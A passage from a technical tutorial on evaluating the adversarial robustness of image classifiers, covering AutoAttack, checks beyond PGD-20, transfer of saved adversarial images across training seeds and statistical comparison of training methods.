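2. Auto-PGD on a targeted version of the DLR loss, with 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
3. Targeted FAB, with 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes. An image counts as broken if the smallest change FAB finds is within the budget.
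4. Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change only if it improves the attack's objective.

For a target class $t$, the second attack maximises

$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)},$$

where $z_{(1)}$, $z_{(3)}$ and $z_{(4)}$ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. The fourth logit is there for a practical reason. With the ordinary DLR denominator, $z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}$, a correctly classified image whose target was in third place would have a loss of exactly −1, and small changes to the image wouldn't alter it.

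Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so the final score counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. An image that survives the first two attacks has taken 1,000 gradient computations, compared with 20 for one run of PGD-20.

The adversarially trained network from the *cifar10 challenge* had accuracies of 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% under the four attacks separately, and 44.04% under all four combined. The combination caused 24 more misclassifications per 10,000 images than the best single attack. Using several different attacks made little difference on this network, but it helps a great deal when one of them fails.

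### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the published figure for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the published one came from a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

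Not all the published figures came from PGD-20, and some covered only part of the test set. The differences therefore measure how well each model was originally tested, rather than the error of PGD-20 in particular.

Three of the CIFAR-10 models show how much the gap can vary.

| | Zhang and Xu | Carmon and colleagues | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.25% | 89.69% | 87.14% |
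| Published robust accuracy | 68.7% | 62.5% | 47.04% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 71.40% | 61.74% | 44.75% |
| Auto-PGD, untargeted DLR | 49.40% | 60.64% | 46.03% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 37.54% | 59.54% | 44.28% |
| Square Attack | 66.88% | 66.63% | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack | 36.45% | 59.53% | 44.04% |

In the published figures, Zhang and Xu's model was 6.2 points more robust than Carmon and colleagues' model. Under AutoAttack, it was 23.1 points less robust than Carmon and colleagues' model, and also less robust than Mądry's older network. AutoAttack lowered the figures for the other two models by only about 3 points each.

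Better steps alone wouldn't have corrected the ranking. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left Zhang and Xu's model at 71.40% robust accuracy, higher than the published figure. Changing the loss to DLR and using five starts lowered this to 49.40%, and targeting each wrong class lowered it to 37.54%. Adding more steps while keeping cross-entropy could have made someone more confident in the wrong ranking.

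### Seven checks, in order

The checks that change one setting of PGD-20 come first because they take the least compute. Except for the test with a very large budget, each check needs to be run only on the images that have survived so far.

| Check | What to run | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | 40 steps, then 100 or more | Accuracy keeps falling |
| More restarts | At least 10 random starts | Worst-case accuracy keeps falling |
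| Another loss | Margin or DLR, and cross-entropy with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000 | Accuracy falls by several points, or many gradient entries are exactly zero |
| Targeted runs | One run towards each wrong class | Accuracy falls by more than about 3 points |
| Gradient-free attack | Square Attack | It breaks more than a few images that gradient attacks missed |
| Very large budget | $\varepsilon=0.5$ with steps of $\varepsilon/4$, on all test images | Accuracy stays above 10% with ten equally common classes |
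| Adapted attack | An attack designed around the defence | It breaks many images that the standard attacks missed |

The 3-point threshold for targeted runs is a rule of thumb based on Croce and Hein's 24 models. Of the seven models where targeting mattered most, five had published figures more than 20 points above their AutoAttack scores.

#### More steps and restarts

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack doesn't succeed more often. They point out that few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

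*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where this check would have found the problem. The defence was a group of networks trained to make diverse predictions, and its creators had tested it with ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$. At a budget of 0.01, tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 250 steps then reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times on each image reduced it to 7%. A different kind of attack then fooled the networks on all the remaining images.

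Doldo and colleagues' loop detection shortens long attack runs. It stores a short fingerprint of each perturbation and stops the run when one recurs. On three CIFAR-10 models with a limit of 1,000 steps, it reduced the number of steps by 46%, 95% and 96% without changing any outcome. It saves few steps in a 20-step run because few runs return to an earlier perturbation that soon.

Even a converged run can miss adversarial examples. On the network of Carmon and colleagues, Doldo's group measured 62.01% robust accuracy after up to 1,000 fixed-size steps on the cross-entropy loss, while AutoAttack lowers accuracy to 59.53%. Most of that gap probably comes from using the cross-entropy loss and not targeting specific wrong classes.

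Doldo and colleagues also argue that fixed-step PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD, but some of their evidence looks unreliable. They report that the same network kept 69.35% accuracy after five 100-step runs of Auto-PGD, while Croce and Hein measured 61.74% after one such run with the same loss. More runs shouldn't make the attack that much weaker, so the higher figure probably reflects a problem with Doldo and colleagues' setup.

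#### Choosing which models to test for longer

Running hundreds of steps on every candidate model can take too much compute. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* tests whether a short attack can identify the models that most need a longer one. The study covers 42 pretrained image encoders with no defence against attacks, at a small $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25. ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its initially correct answers after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost just 2.0 points from the same change.

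Accuracy under the short attack was no guide to the later loss, with a rank correlation of −0.006. A quantity called drift did much better, at 0.811. For each image, it is

$$\rho=\frac{D_{\text{PGD}}-D_{\text{one step}}}{L}.$$

Each $D$ is how far an attack reduced the true class's lead over the initial runner-up, and $L$ is the reduction that the gradient at the clean image predicts. High drift means PGD gained a lot by changing direction after its first step, so more steps may reduce the lead further.

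Seventeen encoders lost at least 20 points under the longer attack. Someone who could retest only 11 of the 42 would find 11 of the 17 by choosing the ones with the highest median drift, but only five by choosing on accuracy under the short attack. The longer attack took 41.03 GPU-hours for the whole pool, compared with 2.15 for the short one. Adversarially trained classifiers may behave differently, since these encoders had no such training.

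#### Another loss and other targets

Robustness results for models trained with an unusual loss deserve particular suspicion. Pang and colleagues proposed a loss that draws the network's output towards a fixed target vector for each class. On one such model with a clean accuracy of 93.52%, Croce and Hein's cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy only to 89.48%, while their targeted DLR attack reduced it to 0.00%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy under the same defence to less than 0.5% by directly optimising the distance to the target vectors.

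Targeted runs take a lot of computation when there are many classes, so a stronger untargeted run would be useful. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) uses cross-entropy to initialise Auto-PGD and then switches to DLR. Its improved version, A+, also begins the DLR phase with a few steps that push the image away from a low-ranked class. Two of the paper's networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100, show the gain.

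| Auto-PGD version | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Time | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s | 44.06% | 213 s |
| DLR | 68.23% | 276 s | 39.59% | 216 s |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s | 39.00% | 215 s |
| A+ | 67.44% | 275 s | 38.94% | 215 s |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 s | 38.81% | 1,241 s |

A+ comes within 0.15 points of the targeted attack on both networks, in about a sixth of the time. Reversing the order of the losses gave 69.55% on CIFAR-10, so the order matters. These networks were all adversarially trained, and A+ may work less well on a defence that masks its gradients.

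#### A gradient-free attack

An attack that doesn't use gradients should do worse than one that does, both on average and on nearly every image. Croce and Hein's table shows how often this check would have worked. Of their 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, seven had published figures more than 20 points above AutoAttack's. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, beat Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss on four of those seven, including Zhang and Xu's model, and on only one other model, whose published figure was 11.5 points too high.

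The check can also miss serious problems. On one model by Wang and Zhang, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left lower accuracy (59.09%) than Square Attack (64.22%), as expected, but AutoAttack left only 29.35%.

The same weakness appears in a test of a model with random internal states. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers and 81.81% under Square Attack. They take the lower accuracy under AutoAttack as a sign that the gradients are informative. But accuracy was only 70.59% on adversarial images made on another network, so the AutoAttack figure overestimated robustness on that test by at least 6 points.

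In Habibi and colleagues' PGD results, accuracy fell from 79.80% with 10 steps to 77.90% with 20, 76.51% with 50 and 76.10% with 100. They reasonably interpret this steady decline as further evidence of useful gradients. By Carlini's doubling test, though, it also means that 20 steps weren't enough for the attack to converge.

#### A very large budget

With a budget of 0.5 on pixels from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey square. The classifier must give that square one label, which is right for only one class. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 10%, and an attack that leaves accuracy well above 10% has failed.

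Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence whose paper reported almost 40% accuracy at this budget. The defence combined many two-way classifiers so that a few errors wouldn't change the final answer. At a budget of 0.031, they reduced its accuracy from the reported 57% to 5% by removing parts of the calculation that made the gradients unreliable and targeting each wrong class in turn.

The step size has to grow with the budget in this check. Twenty steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by only 0.16, so the attack could fail because it never got far enough. Accuracy should also fall steadily as the budget grows. If it rises at any point, the attack at the larger budget missed adversarial examples that it found at the smaller one.

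### Attacks adapted to the defence

A defence that passes the first six checks has withstood some standard attacks, but an attacker who knows the defence can design a new one. Tramèr and colleagues studied 13 published defences and lowered the reported robustness of every one, although most of the original papers had already included adapted attacks. Their attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. They looked for the part of the defence that mattered most, chose a loss that rewarded breaking it, and added complexity only when ordinary gradient descent failed.

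The problem with k-winners-take-all was the jumps in its output. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoother gradient by measuring how the output changed under 20,000 small perturbations of the image. They then ran PGD for 100 steps, which reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from 50.0% to 0.16%. AutoAttack had left a network with this defence at 18.50% accuracy.

An adapted attack can be informative even if it leaves accuracy above zero. One defence mixed each input with random other images and averaged the predictions. Its strongest version, which also used adversarial training, had a reported accuracy of 57%. An attack that averaged gradients over the random mixtures reduced this to 43.9%, close to the baseline model's 42.5%. The mixing therefore added little, if anything, to the robustness from adversarial training.

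AutoAttack can't replace this work. Tramèr and colleagues note that it only partly succeeded on two of the four defences both groups tested, while their own attacks broke those two completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious inputs. More generally, for any fixed attack, someone can build a model that stops it without being robust.

### Current practice on RobustBench

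Croce and colleagues still use AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard test, but they limit which models they accept. A classifier must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output each time it is run on the same image, and run no optimisation loop while making a prediction. These rules exclude many defences that would need attacks designed for them. AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks.

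Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model. The leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy from any accepted evaluation in a separate column, called the best known robust accuracy, beside the AutoAttack score. In April 2026, the top two CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 on RobustBench were these:

| Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, trained with 300 million extra synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
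| The same network with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

MeanSparse changes a network's internal features after training. Under AutoAttack, it appears to raise the network's score by 1.57 points to 75.28%, the highest on the leaderboard and the figure given in the first section. Auto-PGD with BPDA, which replaces the added operation with a smoother one when computing gradients, lowers the score to 73.10%. This is below the original network's 73.71%, so the apparent gain disappears and 73.71% becomes the leading figure.

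### Where PGD-20 is still useful

PGD-20 suits work that needs many quick measurements. During training, a researcher can attack the same 1,000 images from the same starting points after each epoch and watch for sudden changes. This would catch a network like Mądry's FGSM-trained one, which failed completely under PGD. PGD-20 is less reliable for choosing the final model, because the epoch with the highest score may be the one whose gradients are least useful to the attack. Running AutoAttack on the best few candidates reduces that risk.

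PGD-20 also works well for screening out weak models. A model that scores 5% under a valid PGD-20 attack is not robust, and no stronger attack can change that conclusion. A model that scores high still needs a test that takes more compute.

Even in a full evaluation, PGD-20 can go first, so that the stronger attacks need to run only on the images that survive it.

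## Testing saved adversarial images on another trained seed

A PGD-20 run on one trained seed can produce 10,000 saved adversarial images. Testing a second seed on those images takes one forward pass per image, whereas a new attack takes about 20 forward and 20 backward passes per image. However, reusing the images measures how well the first seed's attack transfers to the second seed, not how well the second seed withstands an attack computed from its own gradients.

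Suppose someone has attacked seed A, and seed B comes from a second training run with the same recipe. A re-run on B follows B's own gradients towards B's weak spots, whereas the saved images reflect only A's. If $\delta_i^A$ is the change that the attack found for image $i$ on A, then B's accuracy on the saved images is

$$T_{A\to B}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f_B \text{ predicts } y_i \text{ on } x_i+\delta_i^A\big].$$

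Model B's accuracy on adversarial images saved from an attack on model A, $T_{A\to B}$, measures how well the attack transfers. Each saved image is within the budget of its original, so $T_{A\to B}$ is an upper bound on B's robust accuracy. It is usually a much looser bound than B's own PGD-20 accuracy because the images were perturbed to raise A's loss.

### An independently trained copy

Mądry and colleagues trained a second copy of each of their adversarially trained networks from different initial weights. They then used each copy to make adversarial images and tested the original network on them. The rows below all test the original network and differ only in the source of the images.

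| Attack | Images made on the tested network | Images made on the copy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 56.1% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-7 | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10, margin loss, 30 steps | 46.8% | 78.7% |
| MNIST, PGD, 40 steps, one run | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| MNIST, PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 89.3% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the network's clean accuracy was 87.3%. PGD-7 lowered accuracy by 37.3 points when it used the network's own gradients and by 23.1 points when it used the copy's. On MNIST, the 40-step attack lowered accuracy half as much when it used the copy's gradients as when it used the network's own.

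Strengthening the attack on the copy barely improved transfer. The attack in the last MNIST row used 50 times as many gradients as the one in the row above, which lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on the copy but by only 0.3 points after transfer. The extra gains were mostly specific to the network that supplied the gradients.

Of the three CIFAR-10 attacks, the margin loss was the strongest on its own network and the weakest after transfer. This version of the loss probably stops rising soon after the image crosses into a wrong class, which can make saved images less effective against another model. On MNIST, a version with a cap of 50 was hardly stronger on its own network (93.9% accuracy instead of 94.0%) but transferred better (96.4% instead of 97.0%).

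Adversarial images can transfer between seeds far more often when the networks have had no adversarial training. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, trained ten seeds of each of several CIFAR-10 architectures and tested all 90 ordered pairs with 40 steps of PGD at 8/255. They used only images that both networks classify correctly, and divided the number that fooled the target by the number that fooled the source. This transfer rate averaged 89.9% for ResNet18 and 58.6% for VGG11, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.7 points. They conclude that initialisation doesn't affect transfer, but this means only that the rate is similar for every pair of seeds. About two in five of the VGG11 images that fooled the source network still did not fool the target.

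Transfer rate and accuracy can also rank attacks differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) found that FGSM images had the highest transfer rate in tests on ImageNet models, which included two copies of the same network. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, FGSM images made on the copy did 65% of the damage of direct FGSM, compared with 62% for PGD-7. The PGD-7 images from the copy still left accuracy lower, because direct PGD-7 is a stronger attack than direct FGSM.

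### Why only some images transfer

Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the two networks' gradients at the same image. To a first approximation, a step of size $\alpha$ along the sign of $g_A$ changes B's loss by

$$\alpha\sum_j g_{B,j}\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{A,j})=\alpha\,(2q-1)\sum_j|g_{B,j}|,$$

where $q$ is the share of B's total absolute gradient on colour values where the two signs agree. (This assumes that no entry of $g_A$ is exactly zero.) A step along B's own sign has $q=1$. If the gradients are unrelated, $q$ is about 0.5 and the step achieves almost nothing. At $q=0.6$, it raises B's loss by a fifth as much as B's own step would.

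Mądry and colleagues measured the angles between such gradients on MNIST and found that two standard networks differing only in initialisation had somewhat correlated gradients for the same image. PGD images made against the first network reduced its accuracy to 0.0% and the second network's to 26.0%. When they trained the same pair against FGSM, the gradients were much less correlated, and the accuracies were 0.0% and 54.1%.

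Training on the same data is probably why the networks' gradients are similar at all. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that classifiers learn patterns that help predict the label but can be reversed by a small change to the image. An image that exploits such a pattern should fool any model that relies on the pattern in a similar way. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a contrasting thought experiment in which two models use separate parts of the input. Both models are vulnerable, but images altered specifically to mislead one have no effect on the other.

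Changing only a network's random initial weights can change which adversarial images fool it. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) trained 101 VGG19 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in those weights. They used one network to make 100 adversarial versions of each of 100 test images, then tested all 10,000 on the other networks. On average, each version fooled 36% of them. Their attack stays close to the source network's decision boundary, where its prediction changes, so PGD images would probably transfer more often.

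They also repeated the attack on a second source network with identical settings. Matching images from the two sources gave the same result on a target about 80% of the time, but many of those cases were images that fooled no network. Without those images, agreement fell to 27%. The source's training seed clearly affects which images transfer, although removing shared failures is bound to lower the agreement figure.

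Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) report in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* that networks with the same architecture, training process and test accuracy have different vulnerable spots. They plot the adversarial examples found on each network along two randomly chosen input dimensions, and the points are widely scattered. The plot is weaker evidence than the failed transfers, because attacks from different random starts on a single network also end far apart.

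Two seeds can still be about equally robust. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found that the boundary lies close to a test image in dozens of mutually perpendicular directions, and that its curvature is similar across random seeds. An attack can therefore cause an error on each seed by making a small change in any of many directions, but a change that crosses the boundary on one seed may not reach it on another.

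### Reading a source-by-target table

With three trained seeds there are nine combinations of source and target. The accuracies below are invented for illustration.

| Images made on | Tested on seed 0 | Tested on seed 1 | Tested on seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | **50%** | 64% | 66% |
| Seed 1 | 65% | **49%** | 63% |
| Seed 2 | 64% | 66% | **51%** |

The diagonal holds the three PGD-20 accuracies, each from an attack on the model under test. The other six cells measure transfer.

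The three figures in each column are upper bounds on the same model's robust accuracy, so the lowest is the tightest. Each row shows how three models perform on one set of images. In the bottom row, seed 2 looks 13 to 15 points less robust than the others, although it has the highest accuracy on the diagonal. It scores lower in that row only because the attack used its gradients to make the images.

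Published tables differ in layout and in what they measure. Mądry and colleagues put the target models in the rows. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports attack success instead of accuracy, so high numbers mean that the images transfer well. It calculates the success rate over all the images made on the source model, including those that failed to fool that model, which gives lower rates than Ravikumar and colleagues' method would.

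### What saved images are good for

Saved images can be used to verify a stored score on the model they were made for. If a set that scored 50% now scores about 64%, someone may have loaded the wrong seed, which is an easy mistake when there are several.

Transfer also estimates the risk from an attacker who knows the training recipe but can't get the weights. Such an attacker can train a copy and attack that, as in the 64.2% result. Testing with one copy underestimates the risk, because the attacker can train more. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports a 90% success rate with full access and 35% using one copy trained with a different seed. In that paper, using more copies raised the success rate close to that of a direct attack.

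Katzir and Elovici argue that the threat is small in practice because an attacker can't predict whether a particular image will work. This is reasonable when a failed attempt has serious consequences, since someone trying to get past face recognition at an airport may not accept even a 20% chance of failure. The argument doesn't apply to an attacker who can easily try hundreds of images.

Images saved from other seeds can also be added as candidates in a per-image worst-case score, which Carlini and colleagues recommend. If images from seeds 1 and 2 fooled seed 0 on 40 test images where the direct attack had failed, seed 0's score on the 10,000-image test set would fall from 50.0% to 49.6%. A saved image that doesn't fool the target model can still be the starting point for a new PGD run on that model. The projection must stay centred on the clean image, because centring it on the saved one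 could allow a total change of 16/255.

#### When transferred images beat the direct attack

An attacker with full access to the model can use any image that an attacker without access can, so a direct attack should do at least as well as a transferred one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists the opposite result as one sign of gradient masking, in which a defence obscures useful gradients.

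Ravikumar and colleagues trained some VGG11 networks with Adam and others with stochastic gradient descent, two common optimisers. Direct PGD on the Adam-trained networks broke an average of only 2,829 images, but images made on the other networks fooled them 5,967 times. DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small change, broke about 8,200 images. The largest change it made to an image averaged 0.009, well inside the PGD budget of 0.031, so direct PGD had missed most of the available adversarial examples.

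The result of this check depends on which network the images come from. Mądry's FGSM-trained network was 95.1% accurate on FGSM images made with its own gradients. Its accuracy was 92.2% on FGSM images from another FGSM-trained copy, which would hardly raise suspicion, but only 53.7% on those from a standard network. A second seed of the same defence can have the same gradient masking as the first. Carlini and colleagues recommend a source model as similar to the defended model as possible, but they also suggest trying the undefended baseline and a strong adversarially trained model.

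Passing this check is weaker evidence about gradient masking than failing it. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) found that a network trained with FGSM from random starts was less robust to attacks without access to it than to direct attacks, while networks trained with PGD or TRADES were not. The paper takes the PGD and TRADES results as confirmation that those networks don't mask their gradients, but transferred images may also fail because they came from an unsuitable source.

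### Why a fixed image set can't rank training methods

Testing models on a shared set of adversarial images can give badly misleading results, even though every model gets the same images. The appendix to Mądry and colleagues' paper has an example on CIFAR-10. Its "simple" network is a narrower version of the wide one. In the last three columns below, the images come from independently trained networks, so no model is tested on images made from its own gradients.

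| Network tested | Direct PGD-7 | Images from simple, PGD-trained | Images from wide, PGD-trained | Images from wide, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, standard | 4.1% | 79.1% | 79.7% | 0.0% |
| Simple, PGD-trained | 47.1% | 57.7% | 65.2% | 77.9% |
| Wide, PGD-trained | 50.0% | 72.1% | 64.2% | 86.0% |

On images from the wide PGD-trained copy, the networks rank in exactly the reverse order of the direct attack. The standard network comes first, at 79.7%, although it has almost no robustness. The simple PGD-trained network scores a point higher than the wide one, but on images from a simple copy, the wide one scores 14.4 points higher.

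Adversarial images made on the standard network rank the networks in the correct order, but they are a weak test of the two PGD-trained networks, whose accuracy drops only about 1.5 points from 79.4% and 87.3% on clean images. Ranking robust models on these adversarial images would mostly rank them by clean accuracy.

The bias favours models that differ from the source. In *RAID* (2025), which tests detectors of AI-generated images, transfer from a single detector largely follows architecture families. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) found its strongest transfer, 26.59%, between two models with the same type of encoder, but the rate in the other direction was only 12.76%. Transfer therefore depends on more than similarity, so measuring how alike two models are isn't enough to correct the scores.

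Making the set from several source models would reduce the bias, but a new training method may produce a model unlike all of them. If that model scores high, it could be robust or just have different weak spots, and the only way to find out is to run a new attack on it.

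## Re-running the attack on several trained seeds to compare training methods

To compare two training methods fairly, researchers need to train several models per method, each with a different seed, and run the attack anew on every model. Each seed produces a slightly different network, so if they test only one network per method, a difference in robustness could come from the seed rather than the method.

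### The procedure

1. Fix one attack identity for all the models, before looking at any scores.
2. Fix each method's training settings and the rule for choosing which epoch's weights to test. Make both choices on validation images held out from the training set.
3. Choose the training seeds in advance, at least five per method, and train one model from each.
4. Attack each model afresh, using its own gradients, on the same test images.
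5. For every model and image, save whether the clean and attacked predictions were correct.
6. Report every seed's score, including the scores of runs that went wrong.

*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) follows the last rule by listing five PGD accuracies for a network trained on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100: 22.42%, 22.23%, 22.27%, 22.12% and 22.52%. Readers can check such a list for outliers or run a different test on it. Reporting only the best seed would prevent both. Le and Cao object that choosing the best seed after testing treats the seed as one more setting to tune.

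By default, Pang and colleagues train for 110 epochs with a 10-step attack, which takes about 300 times as much computation as one PGD-20 test. Weakening the test attack therefore saves almost none of the total time.

### Three sources of variation

A PGD-20 score can change with the training seed, the random starts or the choice of test images, and measuring each effect requires a different kind of repetition.

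| Source | What to repeat | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Training, followed by a new attack | Method, settings, attack recipe, test images |
| Random starts | The attack, with a new attack seed | Trained model, test images |
| Test images | The scoring, on resampled or new images | Trained models, attack recipe |

Suppose the training seed gives the scores a standard deviation of $\sigma_T=0.3$ points, and the random starts add $\sigma_S=0.1$. If someone trains $k$ models and averages $r$ attack runs on each, the standard error of the method's mean score is

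$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{kr}}.$$

| Trained seeds | Attack runs on each | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.13 |

Attacking one model a hundred times gives a precise measurement of that model's robustness but almost no information about how robust the model from the next training run would be. Taking the worst case per image over those attacks doesn't change this.

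The choice of test images can matter more than either seed. Sampling 10,000 images gives a single score near 50% a standard error of 0.5 points. Much of this error cancels when models are compared on the same images, because an unusually hard set lowers every model's score. The difference between two models depends only on the images that one classifies correctly under attack and the other doesn't. If there are 1,000 such images, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{1000}/10{,}000$, or 0.32 points. It would be 0.71 points if each model were tested on a separate set of images.

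Some of the apparent variation between seeds may therefore be luck with the test images. Suppose two seeds of one method are equally robust on images in general but disagree on 1,000 of these 10,000, with either seed equally likely to be right. Their scores would still vary with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points each. Le and Cao cite a study by Jordan, who found that seeds with higher ordinary accuracy on one set of test images did no better on average on another. Researchers can use the saved outcomes to run the same check for PGD-20, by splitting the images in half and seeing whether the same seeds lead on both halves.

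Paiton and colleagues used one seed per CIFAR-10 model after checking five seeds on MNIST. The size of the change needed to fool the network varied less between seeds for one image than between images for one seed. One seed may therefore be enough to describe the shape of decision boundaries, but this result doesn't justify comparing training methods with one seed each. Testing every model on the same images largely cancels the differences between images but leaves the differences between seeds.

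### Two methods, five seeds each

The following PGD-20 accuracies are invented. All ten models faced the same attack recipe on the same 10,000 images.

| Training seed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 51.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | 50.9% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 0.34 |
| Method B | 51.9% | 51.3% | 51.5% | 51.8% | 52.0% | 51.7% | 0.29 |

Method B leads by 0.6 points. The variances are 0.115 and 0.085, so the standard error of the difference is

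$$\sqrt{\frac{0.115}{5}+\frac{0.085}{5}}=0.20.$$

Welch's method, which allows the two spreads to differ, gives 7.8 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of about 2.32. The 95% interval is therefore $0.6\pm0.46$, or about 0.14 to 1.06 points. This is evidence that method B has a higher mean PGD-20 accuracy on these images, although the advantage could be small.

With only one seed per method, the result would depend on luck. The models in the table form 25 possible pairs of one A model and one B model. The difference within a pair ranges from 1.3 points in favour of B to 0.3 points in favour of A, and A leads in two of the 25 pairs.

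An appendix to *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows a ranking from one seed that reversed on two others, though for a different robustness problem. It compares the methods RepNoise and BECON by the harmful score (lower is better) of open-weight models after an attack that retrains them for 20 epochs. On the first seed, the only one used in the main results, RepNoise scored 15.74 and BECON 27.47. On the two further seeds, RepNoise scored 44.35 and 36.91, while BECON stayed below 25.

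Even three seeds leave a wide interval. The table below assumes a standard deviation of 0.3 points for both methods.

| Seeds per method | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width of the 95% interval, in points | 1.29 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

*Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), for example, compares the clean accuracy of two versions of its image classifier. Their three-seed means differed by only 0.03 points, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.79 to 1.72, so the paper rightly doesn't treat the close means as proof of equal performance.

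### Equal seed numbers do not make pairs

A shared seed number is a weak reason to subtract A's result from B's and analyse the five differences. Training seed 0 may produce completely different random choices in two programs. Even if both runs start from the same weights, the methods update them differently, so the two final networks may have no chance effects in common.

The example shows how much the matching matters. The ten scores and the mean difference of 0.6 stay the same in every row.

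| How the scores are matched | 95% interval for B minus A |
|---|---|
| Not matched (Welch) | 0.14 to 1.06 |
| By seed number | 0.09 to 1.11 |
| Lowest with lowest, highest with highest | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| Lowest with highest | −0.18 to 1.38 |

If the seed numbers are arbitrary labels, renumbering the runs could produce any of the last three intervals, but it wouldn't change Welch's interval.

Pairing is justified when each pair shares something that affects both scores. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained income classifiers on tables of census data, using the same three seeds for every method. Each seed set the division into training, validation and test records as well as the initial weights, batch order and attack noise. A difficult test set would therefore hurt all the methods, and subtracting one method's score from another's within a seed removes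 that shared effect. In the CIFAR-10 example, all ten models already share one test set, so pairing removes much less.

#### Sharing the random starts

The evaluator can also use the same random offset for image $i$ on every model, which helps most when the models are closely related. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Chao Pan tracked 1,000 validation images through a sudden loss of robustness during training. Pan attacked every checkpoint with PGD-10 from the same starting points, so any change in outcome came from the weights rather than a new random draw. Pan found that 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image did.

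Sharing random starts has little benefit for independently trained models, because a start that leads to an adversarial example on one network may not do so on another. If the starts give each of the ten scores in the example a standard deviation of 0.1 points, even cancelling this variation completely would only reduce the standard error from 0.20 to 0.19. Sharing the starts is still worthwhile because it takes no extra work and makes an exact replay easier.

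### Comparing two fixed models image by image

McNemar's test uses the saved outcomes to compare two particular models. It ignores the images on which both are right or both are wrong. If $b$ images are correct only on one model and $c$ only on the other, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

For seed 0, method A's model scores 51.2% and method B's scores 51.9%. If the two models disagree on 1,000 images, B alone is right on 535 of them and A alone on 465. The statistic is $70^2/1000=4.9$, with a p-value of about 0.03. This test suits someone choosing between two finished models, and it takes into account that both were tested on the same images.

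This test doesn't suit a comparison of methods, because two models trained with the same method may well differ enough to give a significant result. For example, seeds 1 and 2 of method A scored 50.7% and 51.6%. With 1,000 disagreements between them, the statistic would be 8.1 and the p-value 0.004.

Pooling the five seeds into 50,000 image results per method doesn't solve this. The five results for one image are related, and so are the 10,000 results for one model, so the test would greatly overstate how much information the data contain. A better approach is to randomly resample both the trained seeds and the images with replacement, recompute the difference from the saved outcomes, and repeat this thousands of times. The resulting interval accounts for variation from both new seeds and new images, although it is rough with only five seeds.

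### How much trained seeds vary in practice

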